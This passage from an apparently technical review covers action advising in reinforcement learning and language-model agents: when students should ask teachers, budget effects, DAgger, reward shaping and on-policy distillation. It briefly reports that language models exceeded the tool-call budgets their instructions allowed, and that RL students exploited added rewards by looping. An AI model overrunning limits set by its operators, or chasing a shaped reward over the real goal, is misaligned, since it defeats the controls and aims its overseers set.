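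If the agent can't learn, it should ask at A and C, where help saves 35 points. If the only aim is to teach the agent, it should instead ask at B and D, where help saves 67 points later. A frequent mistake isn't always worth a lesson. At step E, for example, knowing what one smudged address says doesn't help the agent read the next.

B and D are together worth 70.8 points when both gains are counted, compared with 38 for A and C. If the agent will do only a quarter of the expected future work, the later gains also shrink to a quarter, so B and D are worth 20.6 points and A and C are worth 35.8. The agent should therefore ask for different help early and late in its working life.

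Adding up points can also hide a serious risk. An operator may not accept a one-in-five chance of deleting the wrong account, no matter how much the calendar lesson would save. Help can prevent an irreversible mistake only if it arrives before the agent acts.

The measure of success determines whether the teacher's own solutions count. The web-agent study counts only tasks the student solved by itself. With SimPO and a call after every failure, the student solved 50 TimeWarp tasks, and the teacher solved about 30 of those the student had failed. If users had also received the teacher's results, the system would have completed about 80 tasks, more than the 73 the teacher solved alone. A company that wanted these extra completed tasks would also have to count them when deciding which calls to skip.

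### Four calls per task

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup in which a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the work and could consult a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to four times per task. The stronger model gave its assessment and recommended next steps in words, and the cheaper model then carried on. Neither model learned from the exchange, so the advice could help only with the current task.

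A separate program, ARIA, decided when to consult. It reduced the situation to three facts: how far the task had progressed (four stages), whether the latest output showed an error, no error or nothing yet, and whether the model had already received advice. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible states. For each one, the program learned from practice tasks whether consulting or continuing alone led to the higher value of

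G = Y − κN

Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, N is the number of consultations and κ is the penalty for each. If κ were 0.025, a consultation would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. The program can't consult after the fourth call, but unlike the teachers that Fachantidis and colleagues trained, it doesn't take the remaining budget into account.

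The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs, in software repair (SWE-bench Verified), terminal work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and customer service (τ²-bench).

| When the cheaper model got advice | Software repair | Terminal | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| Once, at the start | 24.0 | 24.0 | 70.0 |
| At random | 28.0 | 30.7 | 85.8 |
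| When it chose to ask | 29.3 | 30.0 | 87.5 |
| At every opportunity until the calls ran out | 34.0 | 35.3 | 87.5 |
| At the start and end, and when stuck | 41.3 | 34.7 | 83.3 |
| When the learned rule said so | 48.0 | 34.7 | 93.3 |
| *Stronger model alone* | *62.0* | *51.3* | *98.3* |

In software repair, ARIA consulted 2.8 times per task, compared with 2.5 times when the timing was random, so the 20-point difference comes mainly from when the advice arrived. More than half of ARIA's consultations on these tasks came just before the cheaper model delivered its work. Asking at every opportunity is equivalent to early advising, and on a long task it can use up all four calls before the model is ready to deliver.

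The 6.7-point lead over fixed triggers is less certain, since it amounts to 10 more successes in 150 attempts (50 test tasks, three runs each). On the terminal tasks, the learned rule did no better than the triggers. These tasks vary more, and only 27 were available for training.

Left to decide when to call for help, the cheaper model did so about once every two tasks, and usually late. It solved fewer tasks this way than with the learned rule in all three kinds of work.

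Advice also failed when a language model read it but ignored it. This could not happen in Torrey and Taylor's experiments, where the students carried out every suggestion. Ignored advice was the main cause of 58 percent of ARIA's remaining failures in software repair. Even a well-timed call can therefore use up budget without changing what the agent does.

### Keeping to the limit

Telling a language model its budget does not ensure that the model stays within it. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) studied calls to software tools rather than teachers, and found that models systematically exceeded the number of calls their instructions allowed, although most made fewer calls when the stated price rose. ARIA avoids this problem because a program outside the model enforces the limit.

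Training a model to stay within its budget is another option, but the reward is hard to set. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) explains that an agent with too much incentive to ask uses up its requests early, and one with too little never asks. Its method first estimates how useful each intervention would be, then calculates which requests to make and how many to expect in total, and finally trains the agent on the resulting examples. This also limits the number of interventions during training, which a budget that applies only to finished agents does not do.

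A budget can also limit the length of an answer. In *Learning to Ask* (2026), a small model learns both whether to call a larger one and what to ask. After training, it called the larger model on about 20 percent of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics test set, and on 85 percent of those in the harder AIME competition. Before training, it had called less often on the harder problems. When the larger model could give only a short answer, the small one mostly asked it to be brief. When longer answers were allowed, it increasingly sent the whole problem.

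*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many times an agent can interrupt the user with questions. Before each question, a review checks how many interruptions remain and what the user has already said, then approves, replaces or blocks the question. This could prevent the repeated questions that bored and frustrated people in earlier trials with human teachers. But a language model played the users in these experiments, so they didn't test whether people would be less bored or frustrated.

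## How the gain depends on the size of the budget

Most of the experiments described so far used a single budget and compared ways of using it. These comparisons show how much timing matters, but not whether doubling the advice would double the gain. In the few experiments that varied the budget, a larger one helped some students, made no difference to some, and made others perform worse.

### What timing adds at a fixed budget

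In the 2017 Pac-Man experiments by Fachantidis and colleagues, every teacher had the same budget and recommended moves from the same trained policy. Without advice, the weaker student averaged 1,485 points and the stronger one 3,080. The table shows how many points each method of timing the advice added, with the percentage increase in brackets.

| Timing of advice | Weaker student | Stronger student |
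|---|---|---|
| Early advising | 425 (29%) | 33 (1%) |
| Importance advising | 542 (36%) | 83 (3%) |
| Q-Teaching, worst action, no announcements | 563 (38%) | 36 (1%) |
| Q-Teaching, announced action | 577 (39%) | 142 (5%) |
| Mistake correcting | 601 (40%) | 350 (11%) |
| Q-Teaching, worst action, with announcements | 618 (42%) | 155 (5%) |
| Zimmer's method | 660 (44%) | 138 (4%) |

Early advising achieved almost two-thirds of the best method's gain for the weaker student, but less than a tenth for the stronger one, whose 33-point gain was not significantly different from zero. With the same budget, the best method added 350 points for the stronger student, so someone who had tested only early advising might have wrongly concluded that this student needed a bigger budget. Fachantidis and colleagues left other budgets to future work, so their results don't show how much early advice would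 match mistake correcting, or whether any amount would.

The best timing also depends on the game. İlhan and colleagues gave their Atari students 25,000 suggestions, 0.5 percent of the 5 million training steps. One student asked at every step from the start, and another asked at random on half the steps until the budget ran out. Random asking used up the budget in about 50,000 steps, only 1 percent of training, so both students got all their advice very early. Their final scores still differed in some games:

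| Game | Score without advice | Gain from early advising | Gain from random asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,066 | 65 | 104 |
| Freeway | 32.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Pong | 1.0 | 2.8 | 10.5 |
| Q\*bert | 3,155 | −877 | −626 |
| Seaquest | 4,496 | 2,042 | 537 |

Random asking did better than early advising in Pong but worse in Seaquest, and both lowered the score in Q\*bert. These results are averages of three runs with a wide spread, so the Seaquest difference in particular could be partly due to chance.

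Good timing can make up for a much smaller budget. In Breakout, one of the simplified Atari games in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, early advising with a budget of 250,000 suggestions raised the final score by 13 points, while a student that used advice novelty to decide when to ask gained 43 points with 50,000.

### Experiments that changed the budget

Comparing budgets across papers is unreliable because other things differ too. The students in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* had 10,000 suggestions in 3 million steps, while those of İlhan and colleagues had 25,000 in 5 million. Early advising gained 3.6 points in Freeway and 9.4 in Pong with the smaller budget, but only 0.1 and 2.8 with the larger one. In Freeway, the longer training explains most of the difference, because it brought the unadvised student to 32.0 points instead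 of 26.9 and left little for advice to add.

A larger budget also has no effect once the student stops asking for advice. In the 2017 soccer experiment by da Silva and colleagues, agents with the best method used fewer than 400 of the 1,000 suggestions they were allowed, so a budget of 500 would probably have given the same result.

*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* is the clearest test because it changed only the budget. It used two budgets in a small grid with pits and two in the simplified Atari games. The table below adds the 2019 experiment with teams of three agents and a replay of recorded failures from *When and What to Teach*, the 2026 study of web agents. For the games, gains are increases in final score over a student without advice, and the shares are the most advice the budget allowed.

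| Task and timing | Budgets | Share of training steps | Gain | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, early advising | 5,000; 50,000 | 5%; 50% | good; much smaller | falls |
| Grid, random asking | 5,000; 50,000 | 5%; 50% | none; small | starts late |
| Grid, advice novelty | 5,000; 50,000 | 5%; 50% | good; better | rises |
| Asterix, early advising | 50,000; 250,000 | 3.3%; 16.7% | 12.5; 10.9 | flat |
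| Asterix, advice novelty | 50,000; 250,000 | 3.3%; 16.7% | 13.0; 11.9 | flat |
| Breakout, early advising | 50,000; 250,000 | 3.3%; 16.7% | 5.7; 13.1 | unclear |
| Breakout, random asking | 50,000; 250,000 | 3.3%; 16.7% | 32.7; 45.7 | flattens |
| Breakout, asking when uncertain | 50,000; 250,000 | 3.3%; 16.7% | 32.6; 48.3 | flattens |
| Breakout, advice novelty | 50,000; 250,000 | 3.3%; 16.7% | 43.1; 44.5 | flat |
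| Three-agent team, early advising | 10,000; 20,000; unlimited | – | identical | flat |
| Web agent, replayed failures | 45; 84; 111 calls | 41%; 76%; 100% of failures | 20; 35; 40 usable answers | flattens |

In Breakout, the uncertain student gained 32.6 points with a budget of 50,000 suggestions and another 15.7 when the budget rose to 250,000. If it used the whole budget both times, the gain per thousand suggestions fell from 0.65 points for the first 50,000 to 0.08 for the next 200,000. Early advising's scores in Breakout varied so much between runs that its apparent improvement may be due to chance.

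Because the researchers had tuned the asking thresholds for the smaller budgets, a student that asks only above a threshold may have left much of the larger budget unused, as happened in the grid. There, the student that used advice novelty took more advice than the student that asked when uncertain and scored better, so taking less advice was not an advantage in itself.

The web-agent replay shows diminishing returns more directly. Among the first 45 calls to the teacher, 44 percent produced a usable answer. The share fell to 38 percent over the next 39 calls and 19 percent over the last 27. The system first called the teacher on tasks similar to those the teacher had already solved, so the failures it left until last were mostly ones the teacher couldn't solve either. Loosening the threshold increased the number of calls from 79 to 92 but produced only one more usable answer.

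In the live experiments with SimPO, calling the teacher after every failure instead of selectively led to one more solved task for every six to eight extra calls. With DPO, it brought no clear gain. These results don't show how the gain changes with the size of the budget, because the researchers didn't set the number of calls. A student that learns faster fails less often and so needs fewer calls.

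*When and What to Teach* also varied how much of each attempt the student trained on. With limits of two, three and four turns per attempt, the student solved 38, 40 and 41 of 125 tasks, compared with 38 when it trained on whole attempts. These differences are too small to establish the best limit, but they suggest that training on more turns added little. Training on whole attempts took almost three times as much computation as training with the two-turn limit.

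### Why some curves flatten and others jump

Each additional piece of advice helps less when the teacher first corrects the mistakes that would lose the most points, and correcting one mistake doesn't change the loss from the others. Suppose a student is about to make six such independent mistakes, which would lose it 100, 60, 40, 25, 15 and 10 points. The table compares a teacher that corrects the worst mistake first with one that corrects them in random order.

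| Suggestions | Points saved, costliest first | Average points saved, random order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 42 |
| 2 | 160 | 83 |
| 3 | 200 | 125 |
| 4 | 225 | 167 |
| 5 | 240 | 208 |
| 6 | 250 | 250 |

If the teacher corrects the worst mistakes first, each suggestion adds less to the gain than the one before, whereas if it corrects them in random order, each adds the same amount on average. The choice of mistakes matters most when the teacher can make two or three suggestions, and not at all when it can make six, because it can then correct every mistake. Choosing when to advise is therefore most valuable when the budget covers only a small part of the student's mistakes.

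Many tasks give no reward for a partly correct attempt. Suppose a student must make ten correct choices in a row to earn a reward, and without advice it picks correctly half the time. If the teacher advises on b of the ten choices, the student has to get the other 10 − b right by itself, so its chance of success is

P(b) = 1 / 2^(10 − b)

| Choices advised | Chance of reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
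| 2 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 6.3% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |

Each piece of advice doubles the chance of success, but the first six together add only about 6 percentage points, while the tenth adds 50. A budget used on a single attempt therefore adds very little unless it covers nearly the whole sequence.

By the same arithmetic, advice is more effective when it is concentrated. A teacher with 20 suggestions can guide two complete attempts and guarantee two rewards. If it instead gives one suggestion in each of 20 attempts, the student can expect only 0.04 rewards in total. A student that asks at random half the time gets each choice right with a probability of 75 percent, so it gets all ten right in 5.6 percent of attempts. This helps explain why random asking gained nothing from 5,000 suggestions in the grid, while early advising did well with the same number.

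The shape can also change during training. Once the student has learned from some rewards and picks the correct action 90 percent of the time, it completes the sequence without help in 35 percent of attempts. One piece of advice multiplies its chance of success by only 1.11. The student may therefore learn nothing until the budget reaches a certain size, and further advice beyond that may add less and less.

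### When more advice makes the student worse

Early advising did much worse in the grid with 50,000 suggestions than with 5,000, even though the teacher knew the shortest path and gave good advice. With the larger budget, the teacher chose every move in the first half of training, so the student never acted on its own Q-values during that time. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* attributes the poor result to this lack of experience.

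A student needs to make some mistakes because it learns the value of an action mainly by taking it. Suppose that next to a pit, moving right is worth 0.6 and moving left is worth 0, but the student's untrained network estimates "left" at 0.8. After the teacher advises "right" a thousand times, the student's estimate for "right" settles at the correct 0.6. The student's estimate for "left" may still be 0.8 because it has never moved left, so when the advice stops, it walks into the pit. With a learning rate of 0.5, this mistake lowers the estimate for "left" to 0.4, and the student goes right from then on. This problem would not arise if all estimates started at 0, as in the corridor example with pessimistic initial values.

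The student's replay memory may have made the problem worse. It held 10,000 steps in the grid and 100,000 in the simplified Atari games. In both cases, only the larger budget let early advising fill the memory entirely with advised steps.

The amount of advice alone doesn't determine whether this happens. In Freeway and Q\*bert, the students that İlhan and colleagues trained with the longer reuse schedule followed imitated advice on about 15 percent of all training steps, close to the 16.7 percent that the larger budget allowed in Asterix and Breakout. Yet their final score was no worse than with early advising in Freeway and much better in Q\*bert. These students never followed the imitation model in more than about half of the episodes, so they kept gaining experience of their own moves. The games differ too much for an exact comparison, but the result suggests that unbroken advice does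 more harm than the same amount mixed with independent practice. In the grid, too, random asking left about half the moves to the student, and its results improved with the larger budget. The method in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also preserves independent practice, because imitated advice replaces only exploratory moves.

If the teacher is unreliable, a budget that lasts longer can also lead to more bad advice, as it did with importance advising in da Silva and colleagues' study of beginners.

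### Learning speed and final performance

A larger budget can affect final score and learning speed very differently. In Asterix, increasing the budget for early advising from 50,000 to 250,000 lowered the final score only from 23.7 to 22.2, which kept most of the gain over a student without advice. The area under the learning curve, which reflects learning speed, fell from about 24,200 to 18,500. A student without advice reached 11,000, so the larger budget lost over 40 percent of the gain on this measure.

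A delay in the student's learning would explain most of the lost area. If the 200,000 extra suggestions postponed its progress by 200,000 steps, a student tested every 1,000 steps would have about 200 fewer tests at its final level of nearly 24 points. That would reduce the area by about 4,700 points, compared with the actual loss of about 5,750. The final score would hardly change, because the student could still catch up before training ends.

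In Breakout, early advising's final score rose from 59.8 to 67.2 with the larger budget, while the area fell from 52,500 to 51,000. Both changes could be due to chance, but if only one measure is reported, the choice of measure determines whether the extra advice appears to have helped.

Whether final performance or the area under the learning curve is the more useful measure depends on when the student's performance counts. A slow start doesn't matter for a game-playing program that nobody uses until it has finished training, but it does for the web agent, because every task in the stream counts towards its result. Zhan and Taylor's theorem implies that, given enough training, a limited amount of advice should stop affecting final performance, so in long experiments any lasting difference between budgets will be in the area.

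### No general scaling law

These experiments don't support a general formula for how the gain grows with the budget. In Breakout, the same increase in budget improved one student by half and made almost no difference to another. In the grid, it helped some students and hurt others. The studies also measure the budget in different units, since one suggestion may be a single move in a game or a complete solution to a web task.

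Two budgets are too few to determine the shape of a curve, even for a single game and way of asking. In Breakout, the uncertain student gained 32.6 points with 50,000 suggestions and 48.3 with 250,000. A power law, in which every fivefold increase in the budget multiplies the gain by 1.48, fits these results as well as a logarithmic curve, in which each such increase adds 15.7 points. The power law predicts a gain of 22 points for a budget of 10,000 and 72 for 1.25 million, while the logarithmic curve predicts 17 and 64. With a budget of 1.25 million, however, the teacher could choose up to 83 percent of the student's moves, and the gain might well fall instead.

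## Advice compared with demonstrations, rewards and distillation

Besides recommending single actions, a teacher can demonstrate the whole task while the student records it, add to the student's reward, or, in policy distillation, give the student the teacher's probability of taking each action. The table describes the usual form of each method.

| Method | Teacher supplies | Teacher and student share | Student uses the task's reward? | Common problem |
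|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action advice | one action in the student's state | a set of actions | yes | the student already knew, or can't carry out the rest of the plan |
| Demonstrations | the states and actions of whole episodes | actions and a description of states | not in plain imitation | no examples of recovering from the student's mistakes |
| Added reward | a number or a judgement after an action | only a view of what the student does | yes, plus the teacher's | the student pursues the extra reward |
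| Distillation | a probability for every action | the same list of actions | often not | the student copies the teacher's errors |

The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) sorts such methods by where the teacher's knowledge enters the learning process: the reward, the estimated values, the policy or the choice of action. Action advice normally enters at the choice of action.

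### One crossing, four methods

Suppose Pac-Man is at a crossing with a ghost to his left. These are invented probabilities for his next move:

| | Up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Student | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Suppose a student playing a game is about to go left at a crossing. With action advice, the teacher recommends "up", and the student goes up and learns from the result. With a demonstration, the teacher plays the game and goes up at this crossing. The student then trains on the recording to make "up" more probable there, but the recording doesn't show what happens to a player who goes left.

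With added rewards, the student goes left and the teacher takes away some points. The student learns that left is bad but not which other move is best. If the teacher approved only of the best move and the student tried the moves in random order, the student would need an average of 2.25 judgements to identify the best move and would make an average of 1.5 wrong moves before doing so. With distillation, the student gets all four of the teacher's probabilities, so it also learns that right is a reasonable second choice.

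Naming one of four actions conveys at most 2 bits of information, because two yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one out of four. A demonstration of 100 such choices could convey up to 200 bits. A single good-or-bad judgement conveys at most 1 bit. Giving a probability for each of the four actions, to two decimal places, can convey about 17 bits, because there are 176,851 possible combinations.

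More bits don't necessarily help the student more. The advice "up" doesn't help if the student was going up anyway. In an empty corridor, the teacher's choice between two equally good moves conveys a full bit but gains no points, while one "no" at the edge of a pit can save the game. Some of the 17 bits only specify that the teacher goes down 8 percent of the time rather than 7.

### Learning from the student's own mistakes

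The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, in which the student trains to predict the teacher's action in each recorded state. But if the teacher is an expert, the recordings contain only the states an expert reaches. After one mistake, the student may be in a state unlike any of them, where it is more likely to make another.

According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a student that makes a mistake with probability ε in the states an expert visits can lose up to T²ε points more than the expert, on average, over T steps. This assumes that it can lose at most 1 point per step. For example, if ε is 0.001 and T is 100, the student has about a 10% chance of making a mistake during an episode. Its first mistake can ruin up to 100 steps, so the expected loss can reach about 10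 points.

The loss is much smaller if the student's error rate is equally low in the states it reaches itself and an expert taking over could recover from any mistake at a cost of at most u points. The limit is then uTε, which is 0.2 points if u is 2. Ross and his co-authors designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to train the student in those states:

1. The expert performs the task, and the student trains to imitate the recording.
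2. The student performs the task, and the expert labels every state it visits with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The student adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the researchers keep the version of the student that does best in a test.

In one experiment, a person taught a program to steer a kart around a track with no barriers. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. A program trained only on the person's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the program almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

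A second experiment used Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a student that learned only from the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. With DAgger, the student reached such positions during training and learned to get out of them. Ross and colleagues compared the methods after equal amounts of data, so the improvement came from the choice of states.

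Unlike in action advising, a DAgger student has usually moved on by the time the teacher labels a state, so it doesn't carry out the labelled action or find out what reward would have followed. It also imitates the teacher without using the task's reward, which normally limits it to the teacher's level. The labels cover the states the student needs, but the teacher has to label every one of those states.

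### Students that request demonstrations

Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, a paper first published in 2009, had the student choose which states to ask about. Their student is a classifier that predicts the teacher's action and how confident it is in that prediction. It stops and asks in two situations:

- The nearest state with a demonstration is more than three times as far away as is typical between neighbouring examples.
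- The classifier's confidence is below a threshold, usually because the teacher has taken different actions in similar states.

The teacher answers with a single action, which the student carries out and adds to its examples. This is very close to action advice, except that the student learns by imitation and needs no reward. The teacher can also correct a mistake afterwards by saying what the student should have done.

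The experiment compared five methods of choosing demonstrations in a driving simulator. The student's car travelled at 60 miles per hour through traffic moving at 20 to 40, and could only stay in its lane or change lanes. Every method started with the same 300 recorded moves, about a minute of driving. The last column gives the share of time the trained car spent touching another car.

| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations | Time in collision |
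|---|---|---|
| Teacher, anticipating what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Student, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Student, several adjustable thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, correcting mistakes only | 547 | 0% |
| Student with adjustable thresholds, plus corrections | 703 | 0% |

A student with adjustable thresholds needed less than half as many demonstrations as one whose teacher tried to anticipate its needs, but only corrections removed the last collisions. Correcting mistakes without any requests took 156 fewer demonstrations than combining corrections with requests, although it required the teacher's constant attention and the car had 278 collisions during training instead of 188. With a real car, avoiding those extra collisions would clearly be worth the additional demonstrations. The only teacher was one of the authors, so the exact numbers may not hold for other teachers.

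### Turning advice into rewards

A student that learns from rewards can surpass its teacher, but extra rewards may change what it tries to achieve. In the five-square corridor, suppose the teacher adds 1 point whenever the student moves right. The student could then step back and forth between squares 3 and 4 indefinitely, collecting a point with each move right, and never reach the exit. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which a student learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in loops for the same reason.

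Potential-based reward shaping prevents this. The designer gives each state a potential Φ, which estimates how promising it is, and the student receives an extra reward for each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the discount factor γ is 1, square 3 has a potential of 4 and square 4 has a potential of 7, moving from square 3 to square 4 earns 3 extra points and moving back loses them. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such potential-based rewards leave the best policies unchanged, even if the potentials are badly wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that in tasks with finite episodes, every state that ends an episode must have a potential of zero.

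*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, for a student that stores its values in a table, this shaping is equivalent to initializing each state's value to Φ(s). Bad potentials can therefore still slow learning, just as unsuitable initial Q-values can.

A teacher may know that the student should go right without being able to express this as a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed having the student learn the potentials from any reward the teacher chooses to give. They claimed that this left the best policy unchanged if the potentials started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, later found an error in the proof. Adding up the shaping rewards leaves each action's current potential rather than its initial value of zero, and this can change which action looks best. Correcting the error removed the gain in learning speed.

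Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and makes the student more likely to choose the advised actions at first, then gradually reduces this influence to zero. To make the advice safe, they had to use it much like action advice instead of as a reward.

*Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation* shows what can happen without a guarantee. Its student was a hunter on a grid that lost 1 point per step until it caught a randomly moving prey. The teacher, which had trained for 20,000 games, checked every move and reduced the student's reward in one of three ways:

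- **Any move but the teacher's favourite lost 10 points.** The student learned much faster at first, but levelled off after about 2,000 games and finished below a student without a teacher.
- **Only the worst move lost 10 points.** The early gain was smaller, but so was the later harm.
- **The loss was proportional to the mistake.** The teacher's Q-values determined its size, so the teacher had to give feedback at every step.

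The paper suggests that the first teacher kept punishing moves that improved on its own policy. If a shortcut saves two steps but includes one move the teacher punishes, the student gains 2 points and loses 10, so it learns to avoid the shortcut.

In another version, the teacher also rewarded the moves it preferred, and the student hardly learned. A bonus of more than 1 point per step can let the student score more by prolonging the hunt. The experiments did not account for the advice budget, and a human teacher might also have trouble judging moves in time, as people did in Mountain Car.

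### Distillation from the student's own text

Recent work on language models uses distillation to give the student feedback on every token it writes. A token is a word or part of a word, and choosing the next one is the model's action. If the student trains only on texts the teacher has written, it has the same problem as in behaviour cloning: it never practises continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation avoids this, as *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes:

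1. The student writes an answer.
2. At every position, the teacher computes the probability of each possible next token, given what the student has written so far.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

This resembles DAgger, but the expert supplies a full set of probabilities instead of one label. A common measure of the remaining difference is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, where p is the student's probability for an action and q is the teacher's:

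D = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

At the Pac-Man crossing, D is 1.16 with natural logarithms, mainly because of "left". In the simplest version, the teacher scores only the token the student wrote, using log q − log p. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the most common version in earlier work. The score would be −3.0 if Pac-Man went left and +1.8 if he went up.

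However, a student that always went right would never receive the high score for going up. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the reverse divergence does little to correct a student that ignores some of the teacher's good options. One remedy is to sample the action from the teacher at the same positions, where it would choose "up" 60 percent of the time.

*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) takes this approach but weights each of the teacher's actions based on the reward the student could expect after taking it. This addresses the earlier problem of the novice at the bridge, who should copy the expert only once crossing is worth more to it than taking the path. Calculating these weights requires the task's reward. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) instead trains on the teacher's probabilities alone, which is useful when nobody can check whether an answer is right.

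Distillation can require a lot of communication. For an answer of 512 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the teacher would have to supply 51.2 million probabilities. *Beyond Passive Imitation* reduces this to 8,192 by using 16 candidate tokens per position. Scoring only the student's own tokens reduces it to 512.

The student also needs access to those probabilities. *OPRD* (2026) assumes that the two models have the same vocabulary and proposes matching their internal states as well. *OPMD* (2026) also trains the student on the teacher's intermediate computation and reports higher average accuracy than the other distillation methods it tested. Neither method can be used if the teacher's owner provides only finished text.

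When no suitable stronger teacher is available, a copy of the student can act as the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that show the copy extra information, such as a worked example, and have it score the student's attempt. Someone still has to supply the extra information.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Two studies that compared demonstrations with labels for states the learning agent reached had opposite results. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a group. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then trained two versions of the robot. For one, they gave 40 more demonstrations; for the other, they watched videos of 40 of the robot's own attempts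 and labelled what it should have done. The robot succeeded about 60 percent of the time with demonstrations and about 40 percent with labels.

The labels were often inconsistent. When five of the participants tried to reproduce their own controller movements by labelling a video, their labels had a correlation of 0.60 with the original movements for rotation but only 0.22 for moving the arm in and out. Participants also had to imagine the effect of each correction, because the robot didn't carry it out. Someone giving action advice sees the effect immediately, so the result doesn't show that advice would also have done worse. Laskey and colleagues kept the number of attempts equal but don't report how much time each method took.

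Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted the states the expert labelled. They point out that when the cost is counted in whole episodes, no interactive method can improve on behaviour cloning in general. Counting single states changes the result because the student can ask about one state per attempt and learn from the answer before the next. With N labels, their guarantees limit the student's shortfall to roughly

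μH log B / N with labels, and RH log B / (CN) with demonstrations of the same total cost

Here H is the length of an episode, B is the number of policies the student is choosing from, R is the highest possible total reward, and μ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert then takes over. C is the cost of a label divided by the cost of one demonstrated step. Labels have the better guarantee if C is well below R/μ. For example, if R is 1,000 and μ is 50, a label must cost well under 20 times as much as a demonstrated step. If a single mistake can lose the whole reward, R/μ is 1 and labels have no advantage.

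In four simulated robot tasks where the experts were programs, labels worked at least as well as demonstrations for the same expert effort, and on several tasks half as many were enough. The programs labelled each state with exactly the action they would have taken, which the people in the robot-arm study could not do. This is probably the main reason the two studies had opposite results.

Li and Zhang also combined the two methods by spending an eighth, a quarter or half of the budget on demonstrations and the rest on labels. When a label used twice as much of the budget as a demonstrated step, the combination did best, provided a suitable share went to demonstrations. A constructed task shows why combining them can help. An expert walks along a cliff edge and sometimes slips onto a safe slope, where a wrong step leads to a rest area. The expert never enters the rest area, so its demonstrations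 don't show how to leave. A student that starts with labels alone keeps falling off the cliff. Starting with demonstrations teaches the student to stay on the edge, and a few labels then teach it to leave the rest area.

In simulations, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also found it better to begin with demonstrations and then ask which of two behaviours a person preferred. Answering such questions can be much less tiring than giving demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people who answered them rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 among 12 others who guided a robot by hand. This comparison did not measure how much the robot learned for the same effort.

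There is less evidence on action advice. In da Silva and colleagues' soccer experiment, advice helped for longer than recorded demonstrations with the same budget, but the demonstrations came from beginners. In Krening's trial, action advice worked better than about the same amount of praise and criticism. Neither study compared action advice with distillation at equal teacher effort.

### Choosing a method

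If human time is the main limit, a short demonstration followed by advice or corrections is the most promising combination. The demonstration covers the basics without interruptions, and the later help deals with mistakes an expert would never make. The person should see the result of each correction where possible. If nobody can perform the task but people can recognize a good result, judgements or preference questions may be the only choice. A robot could also choose which kind of question to ask. In *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022), it chooses by expected information gain, with an adjustable penalty for each kind.

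Action advice is a good choice when communication is the main limit, because each answer is only one action. This requires the student to decide when to ask, since otherwise it would have to send the teacher every state. Demonstrations recorded in advance need no connection to the teacher during training.

Distillation gives feedback at every step and doesn't depend on finding rewards by chance, if the teacher's probabilities are available and the teacher and student have the same vocabulary. Action advice is easier to use when the teacher provides only its chosen actions or perceives the task differently from the student. It is also safer when the student should eventually surpass the teacher, because the student keeps learning from the task's reward after the advice stops.
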